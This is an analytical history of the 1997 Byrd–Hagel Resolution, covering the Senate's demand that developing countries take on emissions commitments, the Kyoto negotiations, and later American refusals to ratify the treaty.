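Richard Trumka, the AFL-CIO's secretary-treasurer, demanded that all countries be included and that the timetable for reductions not severely damage the American economy. He said the federation was ready to help develop fair ways to address climate change, which is what a conditional supporter would say. But some of his evidence concerned the switch from coal to natural gas in American power stations, which would put miners out of work whether or not China had a target. According to a model the administration used, 57 percent of the emission reductions by 2010 would come from lower demand for coal, largely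 because natural gas would replace it.

Bryce Neidig, a Nebraska farmer who spoke for the American Farm Bureau Federation, thanked Byrd and Hagel for their leadership. In his written statement, he then asked the administration to drop its support for legally binding limits and delay the Kyoto agreement. He complained that competitors such as Argentina and Chile would be exempt, but he also objected to costs he would face even if they were not. He used about 6,400 gallons of petrol and diesel a year, so the 25-cent-a-gallon fuel tax he feared would have cost him about $1,600 a year, regardless of what farmers in Argentina paid.

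Farm groups held this position before the resolution existed. In November 1996, 18 agricultural organisations wrote to Clinton asking him to withdraw support for binding limits until scientists reached a stronger consensus. They too mentioned the exemption for developing countries, but their three requests did not include removing it.

Kevin Fay represented the International Climate Change Partnership, a coalition of companies and trade associations. He welcomed the demand for developing-country commitments but thought it insufficient. He said a treaty with targets for all countries but no emissions trading or similar flexibility would be "just as unacceptable" to his members as one with targets for rich countries alone. Hagel opposed trading, so no treaty could have satisfied both men on this point, but both could endorse the resolution.

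John Dingell, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, wanted more from developing countries than Byrd did. According to the Congressional Record, he had asked the administration whether it would refuse to sign unless America's economic competitors in the developing world accepted "equivalent obligations". Byrd asked only that each country's commitment suit its level of development. Dingell supported taking part in the talks and compared his approach to entering a high-stakes poker game "with an open mind, but not with a blank check".

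This testimony suggests that nearly all the witnesses cared whether developing countries also made commitments, but that few would have been satisfied by that alone. Of these witnesses, the AFL-CIO made the demands closest to the resolution's terms.

### The case for binding developing countries

The demand for reciprocity also needs to be judged on its merits, because an argument can be sound even when some of the people using it have other motives.

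Byrd's main argument was that developing countries' emissions were growing quickly. His charts showed the OECD countries producing a little over half of the world's carbon emissions in 1995, and developing countries overtaking them by 2015. He expected China to pass the United States by the same year, and to burn 42 percent of the world's coal, compared with 16 percent for the United States. China's carbon dioxide emissions passed those of the United States even sooner, in about 2006. A treaty that permanently exempted such countries could not have controlled global emissions, and Kerry and Baucus, who wanted a treaty, agreed with Byrd about this.

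Hagel went further and concluded that leaving out 130 countries would mean "no net reductions" in global emissions. But rising emissions in those countries would not by themselves show that the treaty had no effect. Suppose rich countries cut their annual emissions by 10 units while emissions elsewhere grow by 30. The total rises by 20 units, but it would have risen by 30 without the cuts. The treaty fails to lower the total only if it causes the exempt countries to emit at least 10 units more than they otherwise would have.

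Industry could move to countries without limits and take its emissions with it. Trumka argued that those emissions might even increase, because American plants already met stricter environmental standards. Ford claimed that developing countries would make up every ton saved "and then some".

The Argonne study supports this for the six energy-intensive industries it examined, but Ford's claim covered the whole economy. Cars, home heating and most of the power stations that serve American cities also emit carbon dioxide, and they cannot be moved to Mexico. Many of America's trading partners would also have had to limit their emissions. Chafee noted that the United States had exported $128 billion of goods to the European Union the year before, more than ten times as much as to China. Relocation was therefore a serious danger for aluminium, steel and chemicals, but a much smaller one for emissions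 as a whole.

Byrd's argument about incentives is stronger. A country without an emissions limit has little reason to pay for cleaner equipment when it builds a power station. The station then runs for decades, and replacing or refitting it later is expensive. Meanwhile the country may attract industries that depend on its exemption. McConnell asked what incentive such countries would have to negotiate once they held "an overwhelming competitive advantage". Waiting could therefore allow more pollution and make a later agreement harder to reach.

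Murkowski argued that the United States should take its time, citing a Stanford Energy Modeling Forum estimate that cutting emissions gradually, as old equipment wears out, would cost a fifth as much as making the same cut quickly. The estimate also supports Byrd, because many of China's power stations had not yet been built, and it was cheapest to choose cleaner ones before construction.

This argument does not necessarily require a ceiling on a country's total emissions. Wyden described how Oregon's rules for new power plants limited their carbon dioxide emissions. A similar standard in China would have addressed much of Byrd's concern, although it is unclear whether it would have counted as a "specific scheduled" commitment under clause (A).

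### The case from past and per-head emissions

Senators who voted for the resolution also gave many of the arguments for treating developing countries differently. Murray said that developed countries had historically emitted more per person and could better afford to cut back. Lieberman wanted developing countries' commitments to reflect their "historic responsibility for the problem" and their current capabilities. Bob Kerrey, a Nebraska Democrat, pointed out that the United States emitted the most both in total and per person.

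According to Roberts, Wirth said that the United States produced 20 percent of the world's carbon emissions with 4 percent of its population. On those numbers, the average American emitted six times as much as the average person elsewhere. Roberts replied that in 1990 the country had also produced more than 26 percent of the world's goods and services. His figure shows that the United States emitted less carbon per dollar of output than the world average, but it does not explain why people in richer countries should be entitled to emit more, which was the point in dispute.

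Past emissions matter physically as well as morally. Wirth told Kerry that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for 100 to 150 years, so much of what the industrialised countries had released was still there. Byrd's prepared testimony shows that his projection for 2015 compared annual emissions, but countries with the same annual emissions can have very different totals. If one group of countries emits 4 units a year for 40 years, while another rises steadily from zero to 4 over the same period, both emit the same amount in the final year, but the first has released 160 units and the second about 80.

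Byrd answered that "the time for pointing fingers is over", because everyone would lose if the climate changed. This is a good reason for every large emitter to act, but it does not settle how they should divide the cost.

The historical argument has limits too. It supports deeper and earlier cuts by rich countries, and financial and technological help for poorer ones, but it does not make emissions from a new coal plant in China less harmful. It also fits poorly with the exemption negotiators had agreed to in Berlin, which treated South Korea and Gambia alike despite their very different incomes and emissions.

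The two cases are largely compatible, because Byrd read the resolution as leaving China room to grow under a ceiling of its own. It was harder to settle whether China should accept that ceiling in the first compliance period or a later one.

Each side had a reason to distrust the other on timing. McConnell doubted that developing countries would ever give up an exemption. Those countries could reply that industrialised countries had promised to lead and had not. Kerry reminded Wirth that the United States was at least 10 percent short of its own voluntary target, and Wirth agreed.

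Some senators' arguments for American delay also weakened the case for immediate action by China. Kyl quoted Robert Balling, a climate researcher at Arizona State University, who wrote that postponing climate policies would have "little effect" on how well they worked. If Balling was right, a delay by China would have done little harm to the climate either, and Kyl could object to letting China start later only on grounds of competition and cost. Byrd and Kerry did not have this problem, because they thought both countries needed to start soon.

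## From the vote to withdrawal, 1997 to 2001

### "Meaningful participation"

After the Senate's vote, President Clinton had to decide how much of its condition to pass on to his negotiators. Before he announced an emissions target, RFE/RL quoted him as saying the United States would ask at Kyoto for "meaningful but equitable commitments from all nations". By 22 October, in the White House's *Remarks by the President on Global Climate Change* (1997), he was asking only that key developing nations "meaningfully participate". The speech did not define the phrase, and a Competitive Enterprise Institute newsletter pointed out that its meaning was unclear.

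Clinton did not mention the Senate in that speech. He argued, as Byrd had, that cuts by industrialised countries alone would not stop the buildup of greenhouse gases. He might have said this without the resolution, since American delegates had asked for broad participation at Berlin in 1995. But Fletcher reports that the United States also argued at the talks that meaningful participation was critical to the Senate's approval. The resolution therefore probably explains why Clinton made participation a condition rather than just a request.

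He spoke on the day negotiators began a session in Bonn. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), his words revived the debates of 1995. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, used every opportunity to distance itself from anything that might count as a new commitment. Some members might have discussed a modest step in private, but it was now harder to do so without seeming to give in to an American demand.

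### Two proposals at Kyoto

The Senate's leaders created a group of senators to follow the talks, as the resolution's preamble had recommended, and Hagel chaired it. Kerry, Chafee, Lieberman, Baucus and Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, also took part at Kyoto, as Byrd told the Senate the following month in the Congressional Record (1998). The House of Representatives sent observers too. Vice President Al Gore told the conference that the American delegation would be more flexible. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, complained that Gore should have ruled out any treaty without "China, India, Mexico, Brazil and every other country in the world", according to India Environment Portal's *High anxiety*. Other governments therefore heard a stricter demand from members of Congress than from the American delegation.

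The delegation suggested that developing countries could accept targets that would slow the growth of their emissions. A draft article would have let any of them volunteer for a binding target. The Americans said volunteers could gain money and technology through emissions trading.

Of the five developing countries named in the resolution, South Korea and Mexico supported the article, although Mexico wanted volunteers to be exempt from penalties. Brazil called for its deletion, along with Saudi Arabia, Iran, Bangladesh and others. India objected that it would create a category of countries unknown to the 1992 convention. China argued that a commitment voluntary in name would still limit a country's emissions, and that volunteers could lose their status as developing countries under the convention. Uganda's delegate predicted that voluntary commitments "would not be voluntary years from now".

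Supporters tried to calm these fears. Samoa, speaking for 35 parties and the small island states, said that the article imposed nothing on anyone. Argentina, with British support, proposed a ban on discrimination against countries that did not volunteer. But the conference worked by consensus, and in the last hours its chief negotiator, Raúl Estrada Oyuela of Argentina, deleted the article after finding none. In the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's assessment, India and China had exhausted the article's supporters by first leading a long debate on emissions trading.

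Even if the article had survived, it would not have met clause (A) of the resolution, because the Senate wanted an agreement that "mandates" commitments from developing countries. Any country that volunteered would have been bound by its target, but the treaty would not have obliged any developing country to volunteer.

New Zealand had a different plan, which it called double conditionality. Its delegate said voters in industrialised countries needed assurance that developing countries would later accept binding limits. Under the plan, governments would agree by 2002 on commitments for all but the least developed countries, to begin in a third commitment period, after 2014. In return, the developing countries would be released from their commitments if the industrialised countries failed to meet their Kyoto targets.

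This reciprocity condition protected both sides, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia backed it. The European Union noted that the Berlin Mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries, but was willing to start a review that could lead to later commitments for all countries. The Group of 77 and China said "no" and refused even to join a smaller group to discuss the idea. Brazil's delegate summed up one developed country's position as "if you don't deliver, we won't deliver" and replied, "until you deliver, we don't discuss."

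Even if developing countries had agreed to limits beginning after 2014, the plan would not have met the Senate's condition that their limits apply in the "same compliance period" as the American target. That target was to apply from 2008 to 2012. The administration was therefore supporting the kind of agreement that the Senate had advised it not to sign.

The Americans accepted a tougher target at Kyoto without getting either proposal adopted. Stuart Eizenstat, the chief American negotiator, said the change from Clinton's offer of 1990 levels to 7 percent below them was smaller than it looked, because the final rules gave credit for forests. In *Under Secretary of State Eizenstat on New Kyoto Climate Protocol* (1997), he estimated that the original offer meant emissions about 30 percent below what they would otherwise have been, and the final target 32 or 33 percent below.

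Eizenstat called the lack of developing-country participation "perhaps the single disappointment and regret". He pointed to one "down payment", the Clean Development Mechanism, which allowed companies in industrialised countries to pay for projects that cut emissions in developing countries and count the reductions towards their own country's target. For example, a power company might modernise an inefficient plant in India and earn credits for the carbon dioxide saved. India would take part without any limit on its total emissions, so the mechanism did not meet clause (A) either.

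Clinton, too, said he wished the treaty were "a little stronger on developing nations' participation" (Clinton, 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Accepting the text did not break his October promise not to "assume binding obligations", because those would come only with ratification.

### From refusing to sign to refusing to submit

On 29 January 1998 Byrd told the Senate that the Protocol met neither of the resolution's standards and had "virtually no chance" of winning two-thirds of the votes. He was plainly right about clause (A), but he had less evidence for his claim about clause (B). He said nobody yet clearly understood the treaty's effect on the American economy, so he could not rule out serious harm. The administration still had not produced an analysis of the costs for each sector.

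Outside estimates did not settle how much the treaty would cost. *Warming issues* (Crow, 1998), an article for the oil and gas industry, reported a forecast by David Montgomery of Charles River Associates that the treaty would cost about 2 percent of GDP, or $175 billion a year, by 2010. Joseph Romm, an Energy Department official, replied that the figure left out international emissions trading. Eizenstat promised that the government's own analysis would show "reasonable" costs.

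Byrd praised the negotiators for winning emissions trading and did not ask Clinton to abandon the treaty. He said their next task was to bring the main developing-country emitters into binding commitments for 2008–2012, though he accepted that these commitments could vary with each country's circumstances. He said of a country's best effort that "we will know it when we see it". This standard left room for a deal but gave negotiators no numerical target.

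Hagel took a harder line. In February he urged the administration to consider not signing at all, arguing that signing a flawed treaty would give away "our leverage and negotiating strength". Crow reported that the administration was then again pledging not to sign until it had persuaded developing countries to reduce their emissions. Eizenstat planned to ask the Group of Eight and other international bodies to lobby those countries, and to ask the World Bank to stop financing energy projects that contributed to global warming.

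By July the pledge had changed. Fletcher then expected the United States to sign, and described the administration's condition as applying to the treaty's submission to the Senate, although the resolution's advice was about signing. With the condition on submission, Clinton could sign the treaty, keep negotiating about developing countries, and avoid a vote he expected to lose.

### Argentina's offer and the American signature

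After Kyoto, American officials promoted voluntary, indexed targets in meetings with several developing countries, including China. An indexed target changes with another measure, such as the size of the economy. According to *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010), these efforts had no immediate success.

Argentina was a natural country to go first. Its president, Carlos Menem, had told Clinton in October 1997 that a global problem required a global answer, and Clinton had praised him for it in his speech the following week. Argentina's delegates had also worked to save the article on voluntary commitments. In November 1998 Argentina hosted the next climate conference, in Buenos Aires, where Menem announced that his government would accept a target for the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Argentina would take on the target voluntarily,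 since no treaty required it to, but would then be bound by it.

Peter Burleigh, an American diplomat at the United Nations, signed the Kyoto Protocol for the United States on 12 November, within 24 hours of Menem's statement. The timing strongly suggests that the administration was responding to Menem's offer, which had given it the first evidence that its approach to developing countries could work. But the treaty was open for signature only until March 1999, so Clinton would soon have had to decide anyway, and Argentina's offer may have affected when the United States signed more than whether it signed.

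Menem's announcement did not include a finished target. Over the next year the Argentine government worked closely with American advisers on a proposal tied to carbon intensity, the amount a country emits for each unit of GDP. Under a simple target of this kind, a country that now emits 100 million tonnes a year might promise to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 10 percent. It could then emit 90 million tonnes if its economy did not grow, or 135 million if its economy grew by half. The country would have to become more efficient, but it could keep its promise and still grow, which answered Colombia's objection at Berlin about the right to development.

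Kazakhstan made a similar move at Buenos Aires. The former Soviet republic was not listed in Annex I, but it announced that it intended to join the list and take on a target.

Argentina's offer went some way toward meeting Byrd's demand as he had described it. In January he had named Argentina, with China, India, Brazil and Mexico, among the advanced developing countries whose growing emissions worried him, and he was willing to accept limits that left room for growth. But the Protocol still required nothing new of developing countries and had no procedure for those that volunteered, so a senator who read clause (A) literally had no reason to change his mind.

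The offers also did not come from China, India or Mexico, the countries senators had focused on in the July debate. A limit in Argentina or Kazakhstan would not have stopped an American steelmaker from moving to any of those three. At best, the large emitters might later have followed with offers of their own. Kyl had warned in July that developing countries might receive lax targets, and a limit that rose with the economy was open to that complaint. A target for Argentina would also have done little to lower American energy costs, the concern of clause (B).

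For these reasons, the offers fell short of the resolution's terms, which probably explains why the Senate did not change its position. No vote tested this, because Clinton never submitted the treaty to the Senate, even after the United States had signed it and one or two countries had volunteered commitments.

### The House and the spending riders

The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties, but on 31 July 1997, six days after the Senate's vote, Joe Knollenberg, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.Res. 211, a House resolution with nearly the same two conditions. It had 102 cosponsors. The House referred it to a subcommittee on trade and took no further action.

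Spending bills gave the House more power. A series of riders associated with Knollenberg barred agencies from spending money to implement the Kyoto Protocol before the United States had ratified it. Riders are provisions that legislators add to a bill on another subject, in this case the annual bills that fund the government. Unlike the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, a rider has legal force once the President signs the bill.

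The riders also differed from the resolution in their condition, which was American ratification rather than a commitment by developing countries. Even if China had accepted a binding target in 1999, agencies still could not have spent money on implementing the treaty until the Senate had consented and the President had ratified it. The riders were therefore not reciprocity conditions, although many of the same people supported both the riders and the resolution.

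Clinton had given his critics some grounds to suspect that he would act on the treaty before it was ratified. In October 1997 he had said that "we cannot wait until the treaty is negotiated and ratified to act". His budget for 1999 asked for $3.6 billion in tax credits for efficiency and renewable energy and $2.7 billion for research, over five years. Eizenstat told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that this was simply good energy policy. Hagel promised hearings to make sure the administration was not implementing the treaty early.

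It was hard to say who was right, because a tax credit for an efficient furnace lowers emissions whether or not a treaty exists. A rule capping emissions at the Kyoto level would have been a much clearer violation of the riders. Congress also wanted to know what the government was spending, and the 2001 act funding foreign operations required an account of federal climate programmes, which Bush (2001) provided in *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker*.

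Clinton was already withholding the treaty from the Senate, so the riders were not what kept it from getting there, but they may have made it harder to join later. Eizenstat argued that delaying emission reductions would make them more expensive. If he was right, each year that agencies could not prepare for the 2008 target made the treaty more expensive, and so more likely to fail the "serious harm" test.

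### Bush's letter of March 2001

During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush opposed the Kyoto Protocol but promised legislation to control four pollutants from power plants, including carbon dioxide. On 6 March 2001, six weeks after Bush took office, Hagel and three other Republican senators, Jesse Helms, Larry Craig and Pat Roberts, wrote to ask him for his views on the protocol and the legislation.

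He replied a week later. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), he opposes the Protocol "because it exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and "would cause serious harm to the U.S. economy". These objections match the resolution's two conditions, the second almost word for word. The 80 percent must refer to the world's population. Eizenstat had told senators in 1998 that the industrialised countries produced more than 70 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, so the exempt countries' share of emissions was much smaller.

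Bush then wrote that the Senate's 95-0 vote for the resolution showed a "clear consensus" that the Protocol was unfair and ineffective. But the senators had voted in July 1997, more than four months before the Protocol existed. They had opposed any treaty with certain features, and the finished treaty plainly had one of them, so Bush could fairly infer that most of the 95 would object to it, but not that they all thought it ineffective. Kerry, Lieberman and Chafee had voted for the resolution while hoping that negotiators would return with a treaty they could support.

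Bush also used the condition differently from Byrd. In January 1998 Byrd had treated the missing commitments as work for the administration to finish. In his letter, Bush neither said what developing countries would have to do for the United States to join nor offered to negotiate with them about it. He promised to work with "friends and allies" on technology and market incentives.

In the same letter, Bush dropped his campaign promise on carbon dioxide. His reasons were higher electricity prices, a shift from coal to natural gas, energy shortages in California, and "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about climate change. None of these reasons depended on what China or India did. This suggests that he was closer to an opponent than to a conditional supporter, at least of near-term limits, although he never had to respond to a Chinese offer.

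On 29 March Bush repeated both objections beside Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, and said he would "not accept a plan that will harm our economy and hurt American workers", according to edie's *Bush pulls out of Kyoto Protocol*. He was announcing that he would not seek ratification. People commonly call this a withdrawal, although the United States had never ratified the Protocol and so had no obligations under it.

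Neither Clinton nor Bush submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, so the Committee on Foreign Relations had no treaty to report and senators never voted on whether to consent to it. The only recorded Senate vote Bush could cite was the July 1997 vote on the Byrd–Hagel Resolution.

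## How far the resolution explains US non-participation

Because the Byrd–Hagel Resolution had no legal force, it could keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol only by changing what people expected or were willing to do. It may have signaled to Clinton that the Senate would reject the treaty. It may have caused senators to oppose a treaty they would otherwise have supported. Or Bush may have used it as an excuse for a decision he had made on other grounds.

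### Bargaining abroad for a vote at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain with foreign governments. At the second, people in each country argue about whether to ratify the result. A leader plays at both levels, and a concession that makes sense abroad can be politically ruinous at home. Legislators can only accept or reject the agreement, because any change they make reopens the negotiations unless the other parties approve it.

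A country's *win-set* is the set of international agreements that its legislature would ratify. A treaty is possible only if the win-sets of the countries involved overlap. A two-thirds rule makes a win-set smaller than a simple majority would. A win-set is also smaller when the country would lose little if talks failed, because legislators compare the treaty with having no treaty. Putnam thought that most citizens of a large, self-sufficient country like the United States lose relatively little when talks collapse.

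Suppose other governments would ratify a treaty only if it required the United States to cut its emissions by at least 5 percent, and a simple majority of senators would accept a cut of up to 15 percent. If a simple majority were enough, negotiators could settle anywhere between 5 and 15 percent. If the two-thirds rule lowers the Senate's limit to 8 percent, they must settle between 5 and 8, which is cheaper for the United States. If it lowers the limit to 3 percent, no treaty is possible.

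A smaller win-set can therefore help a country's negotiators, as long as it still overlaps with the other side's. The economist Thomas Schelling had made this point in 1960, writing that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". The US secretary of state used this kind of argument in the Panama Canal talks, repeatedly warning the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Schelling also saw that a negotiator who cannot make concessions will reach a stalemate if the other side cannot concede enough.

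Putnam used the term *involuntary defection* for a government's failure to keep a promise because it cannot get the agreement ratified at home. In a voluntary defection, the government could keep its promise but chooses not to. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart, and a leader may have reason to present a voluntary defection as involuntary.

Kyoto is a puzzle for this theory, which predicts that negotiators who know every country's win-set will never propose a treaty that a legislature would reject. More than four months before the conference ended, the Senate had announced that it would not accept a treaty without developing-country commitments. The American delegation agreed to one anyway, after shaping much of its design. Hovi and colleagues call Kyoto a deviant case for the theory. Michael Zammit Cutajar, who then headed the climate convention's secretariat, called the outcome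 "something of a mystery".

### Whether tied hands helped the negotiators

In October 2003 Byrd told the Senate that he had meant to help the American delegation. He said the resolution "enabled our negotiators to walk into talks and point to the ever-present Congress" (Congressional Record, 2003). His reasoning about Kyoto matches Schelling's argument that negotiators can gain leverage when limits at home restrict what they can concede.

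Byrd was speaking six years after the vote and was angry about Bush's climate policy, so he had reason to present the resolution as constructive. But his earlier conduct largely supports him. In June 1997 he called his demand a "treaty enhancer". According to the Congressional Record (1998), he wrote to Clinton four days after negotiators completed the treaty, advising him on how to pace developing countries' commitments. In January 1998 he described the Kyoto decisions as the first part of "an ongoing work in progress", which suggests he expected the talks to continue.

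The resolution may have strengthened the American negotiators. A German interviewee told Hovi and colleagues that it "was clearly a bargaining chip and it was used". The Americans knew how much the Europeans wanted them in the treaty, and pressed for flexibility on emissions trading and credit for carbon absorbed by forests. They won much of what they asked for. These concessions lowered the cost of the American target, which helped address clause (B) of the resolution, on serious harm to the economy.

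Clause (A) required concessions from China, India and the other developing countries, which did not want to give up the exemption they had won at Berlin. Another German said that other countries dismissed as "wishful thinking" the American attempt to use the resolution to pressure them. American negotiators could therefore use the Senate to win concessions on cost, but not to win the commitments the Senate had demanded.

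The US delegation also weakened its own position. It insisted on a target of 1990 levels until Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. According to one German, European delegations concluded that they "could strike a deal on their own terms". When negotiators agree to more than they said their legislature would accept, the other side has little reason to believe their next warning.

### What participants in the talks recalled

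Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 people (nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans) who had taken part in or observed the climate talks. They included officials from the German and Norwegian environment ministries, environmental campaigners, researchers, and former members of Clinton's White House and State Department. Most of the interviews took place in 2008, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

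The researchers first asked each person an open question about why the United States had not joined, without revealing their own explanations. They then read three explanations aloud, word for word, and asked for comments. Finally, they asked whether another explanation was more plausible, and nobody offered more than the beginnings of one. Each of the three explanations drops one assumption behind the prediction that negotiators will agree only on what legislatures will ratify.

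One explanation drops the assumption that negotiators know each other's win-sets, the agreements each side could get ratified at home. On this account, foreign delegations thought the Senate was bluffing, and the Clinton administration thought it could satisfy senators later through side agreements with developing countries. Several Europeans recalled paying little attention to the resolution. One German said, "Parliaments pass resolutions all the time, without governments paying attention." Another remembered a widespread belief that the president could override the Senate if he really wanted to. A Norwegian said the Europeans suspected the Americans of "hiding behind the Senate".

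Other interviewees doubted that experienced delegations could have misread a 95–0 vote. One American said that at least 67 senators would have had to switch sides. The minimum was actually 62, counting the five absent senators as supporters, but that would still have been an enormous reversal.

The explanation that found the least support is that Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it, because they saw Kyoto as a first step and expected the Americans to join eventually. One German said the Europeans would concede only so much for American membership, because bringing home a much weaker treaty would have meant "big trouble" with voters. The rules on entry into force give this explanation some support. They required ratification by 55 countries, including Annex I Parties that produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions, so the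 treaty could take effect without the United States.

Most interviewees rejected this explanation. An American asked why the European Union would have conceded so much on emissions trading if it had been content to lose the United States. A Norwegian said that few people at Kyoto considered a treaty without American participation. Two interviewees added that the argument about long-term benefits became common only after Bush rejected the treaty, mostly among environmentalists trying to make sense of what had happened.

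The explanation with the most support, which was also the most disputed, allows that negotiators may have aims of their own. On this account, Clinton and Gore had already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that would make them look climate-friendly. "Clinton was not even thinking about sending the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate," said one American. Another said the administration had no strategy for getting it through. Such a strategy would have required champions inside the Senate and pressure from coalitions of states and industries outside it.

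Both supporters and critics called this explanation cynical. The critics replied that Clinton and Gore genuinely cared about climate change. They pointed to a White House task force that held public events and discussed emission reductions with industry after Kyoto. One Norwegian said the administration had tried at a later conference in The Hague to negotiate a less ambitious treaty that the Senate could ratify. A German who had known Gore for ten years by 1997 thought Gore had hoped to win over his former Senate colleagues.

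Much of this dispute is about motive. One American interviewee defended Clinton, saying he signed the treaty because he felt it was right but had no intention of submitting it. A president can sign out of conviction while expecting the Senate to refuse. The interviews are therefore better evidence that the administration had little hope of ratification than that it wanted only good publicity. If Clinton had mainly wanted to make Republicans look bad, he could have submitted the treaty and let them vote it down.

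Hovi and colleagues don't report how many people supported each explanation, so the ranking rests on their own reading of the interviews. Opinion also varied by country, with Norwegians giving most support to the idea that delegations thought the Senate was bluffing, while Germans and Americans favoured the idea that Clinton had given up.

The interviewees were recalling events from about ten years earlier. They knew that Bush had rejected the treaty, and at least one spoke after Gore had won the Nobel Peace Prize, which may have affected what they remembered. The researchers also lacked the time and money to interview anyone from a developing country. They therefore could not ask Chinese or Indian negotiators whether they had taken the resolution seriously, although clause (A) depended on those countries.

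All three explanations also take the Senate's opposition as given. They address why negotiators produced a treaty the Senate would not accept, but not whether senators would have accepted it if the resolution had never existed.

### Whether 67 senators would have consented without it

When Clinton signed the treaty in 1998, the Senate had 55 Republicans and 45 Democrats. Even if every Democrat had supported the treaty, he would have needed 22 Republicans. Of the Republicans who spoke in the July 1997 debate, only Chafee had clearly favoured acting on climate change.

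Clinton could not count on every Democrat either. The sponsors listed in the Congressional Record when Byrd introduced the resolution included Carl Levin of Michigan, John Glenn of Ohio, Wendell Ford of Kentucky, and Byron Dorgan and Kent Conrad of North Dakota. Cars, manufacturing, coal or farming mattered greatly in each of these states. If those five had opposed the treaty, Clinton would have needed 27 Republican votes.

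Congress had resisted raising energy costs before the resolution existed. In 1993, Clinton proposed a broad tax on energy. Democrats controlled both houses, and the tax needed only simple majorities because it was part of a budget bill, but Congress did not pass it. Tjernshaugen (2005), in *United States participation in future climate agreements*, writes that domestic climate policy was afterwards limited to modest efficiency standards, tax incentives and voluntary measures. Senators might have accepted a different policy, since a tax is an especially unpopular way to reduce emissions, but the defeat shows that opposition to higher energy costs did not depend on a treaty that exempted China.

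The Senate first voted on binding limits for American emissions on 30 October 2003, the day of Byrd's speech. The bill, by Lieberman and the Arizona Republican John McCain, would have returned emissions to their 2000 level by 2010 and allowed companies to trade permits. Kyoto's target of 7 percent below the 1990 level was much harder to reach, yet the milder bill still lost by 55 votes to 43. Approving a treaty takes 67 votes if all senators vote, 24 more than the bill received. Its sponsors had not expected to win and said they would count more than 40 votes as a success, according to the American Institute of Physics report *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003).

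This vote is imperfect evidence about 1998 because some senators had changed and a Republican president now opposed binding limits. The resolution's argument was also still in use. George Voinovich, an Ohio Republican, called the bill a first step towards joining Kyoto and complained that China, India, Brazil and South Korea were exempt. But he also said that "carbon caps are lethal to our economy" and that any cap would drive power stations from coal to natural gas, an objection that a Chinese target would not have removed. Tjernshaugen notes that senators from the major coal-producing states were much more likely to vote against the bill, and that some Democrats joined them.

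The United States has also failed to ratify environmental treaties unrelated to climate. Bang, Hovi and Sprinz (2012), in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements*, counted 11 major agreements that presidents signed between 1989 and 2011 but that the United States had not ratified. Seven stalled in the Senate, and presidents never submitted the other four, including Kyoto. The Byrd–Hagel Resolution concerned only climate agreements, so it cannot explain why agreements on other subjects went unratified. For example, the United States signed the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals in 2001 but had still not ratified it in 2012, because Congress had not passed the changes to pesticide and chemicals law that the convention required.

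Bang and colleagues argue that the United States ratified environmental treaties more readily before 1990 because those treaties often matched existing US law, while later ones more often required controversial new laws. Passing such laws in Congress usually takes 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which is extended debate used to delay or block a bill. Kyoto would have required a new law because the United States had no limit on carbon dioxide emissions. A senator from a coal state therefore had reason to oppose the treaty regardless of party or the resolution.

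Their count includes only failures, so it can't show what share of agreements the United States ratified. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 and a convention on desertification in 2000, but both required little of it. These cases fit the argument that the Senate objected to costly domestic changes rather than to environmental treaties as such.

Former officials also doubted that they could have won the Senate vote. One American told Hovi and colleagues that the administration would not submit the treaty without commitments from key developing countries "because we knew it was going to be shredded". He thought such commitments might have moved a few senators, but not enough. He was describing the Senate after it adopted the resolution, so his judgement cannot show how senators would have voted without it. But taken with the earlier defeat of the energy tax and the number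 of Republicans Clinton needed, his account makes ratification very unlikely even without the resolution.

### What the resolution changed

The evidence best supports the view that the resolution served as a signal, showing Clinton before Kyoto that a treaty without developing-country commitments would fail in the Senate. Bang and colleagues write that the vote "essentially made it pointless" for him to submit the treaty. The vote was a less reliable guide to how senators would treat a binding climate agreement that included China. According to Tjernshaugen, supporters of international cooperation voted for the resolution because they preferred a unanimous result to losing by a large margin. Their votes made opposition to a treaty look more complete than it was, but their reasoning suggests that they already expected to lose.

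The resolution may also help to explain, more narrowly, why the Senate never voted on Kyoto. It put 95 senators on record, so any who later supported Kyoto would have had to explain the change. It also set a written test that Argentina's voluntary target could not meet. Without the resolution, Clinton might have risked submitting the treaty. The Senate would probably have rejected it, as it did the nuclear test ban treaty he submitted, which lost by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. On this view, the United States would have stayed out of Kyoto even without the resolution.

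For Bush, the resolution looks more like an excuse. He had opposed Kyoto during his campaign, and he abandoned his promise to limit carbon dioxide for reasons that did not involve developing countries. In his 2003 speech, Byrd accused the administration of using the resolution "as cover to simply walk away from the table". He said Bush could have stayed in the talks and sought a binding treaty that met the Senate's conditions.

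The Bush administration's conduct abroad supports Byrd's charge, though Byrd had an interest in separating his resolution from its most famous result. The European Union, Japan and Norway wanted to open talks on new commitments to follow or supplement the Kyoto targets. Tjernshaugen reports that the administration joined most developing countries in opposing such talks. China and India could have accepted binding limits under the climate convention only in talks like these.

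## What happened to the demand when developing countries made commitments

By the end of 2015, almost all developing countries had submitted emissions targets of some kind. If the lack of such commitments had been the real obstacle in 1997, American support for limits should have grown as developing countries made them.

Over the same years, the case for including developing countries became stronger. China's annual emissions passed America's about nine years earlier than Byrd had forecast. By 2022 China ranked first, the United States second and India third, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump directs US withdrawal from 66 organisations, including UN Climate Convention*.

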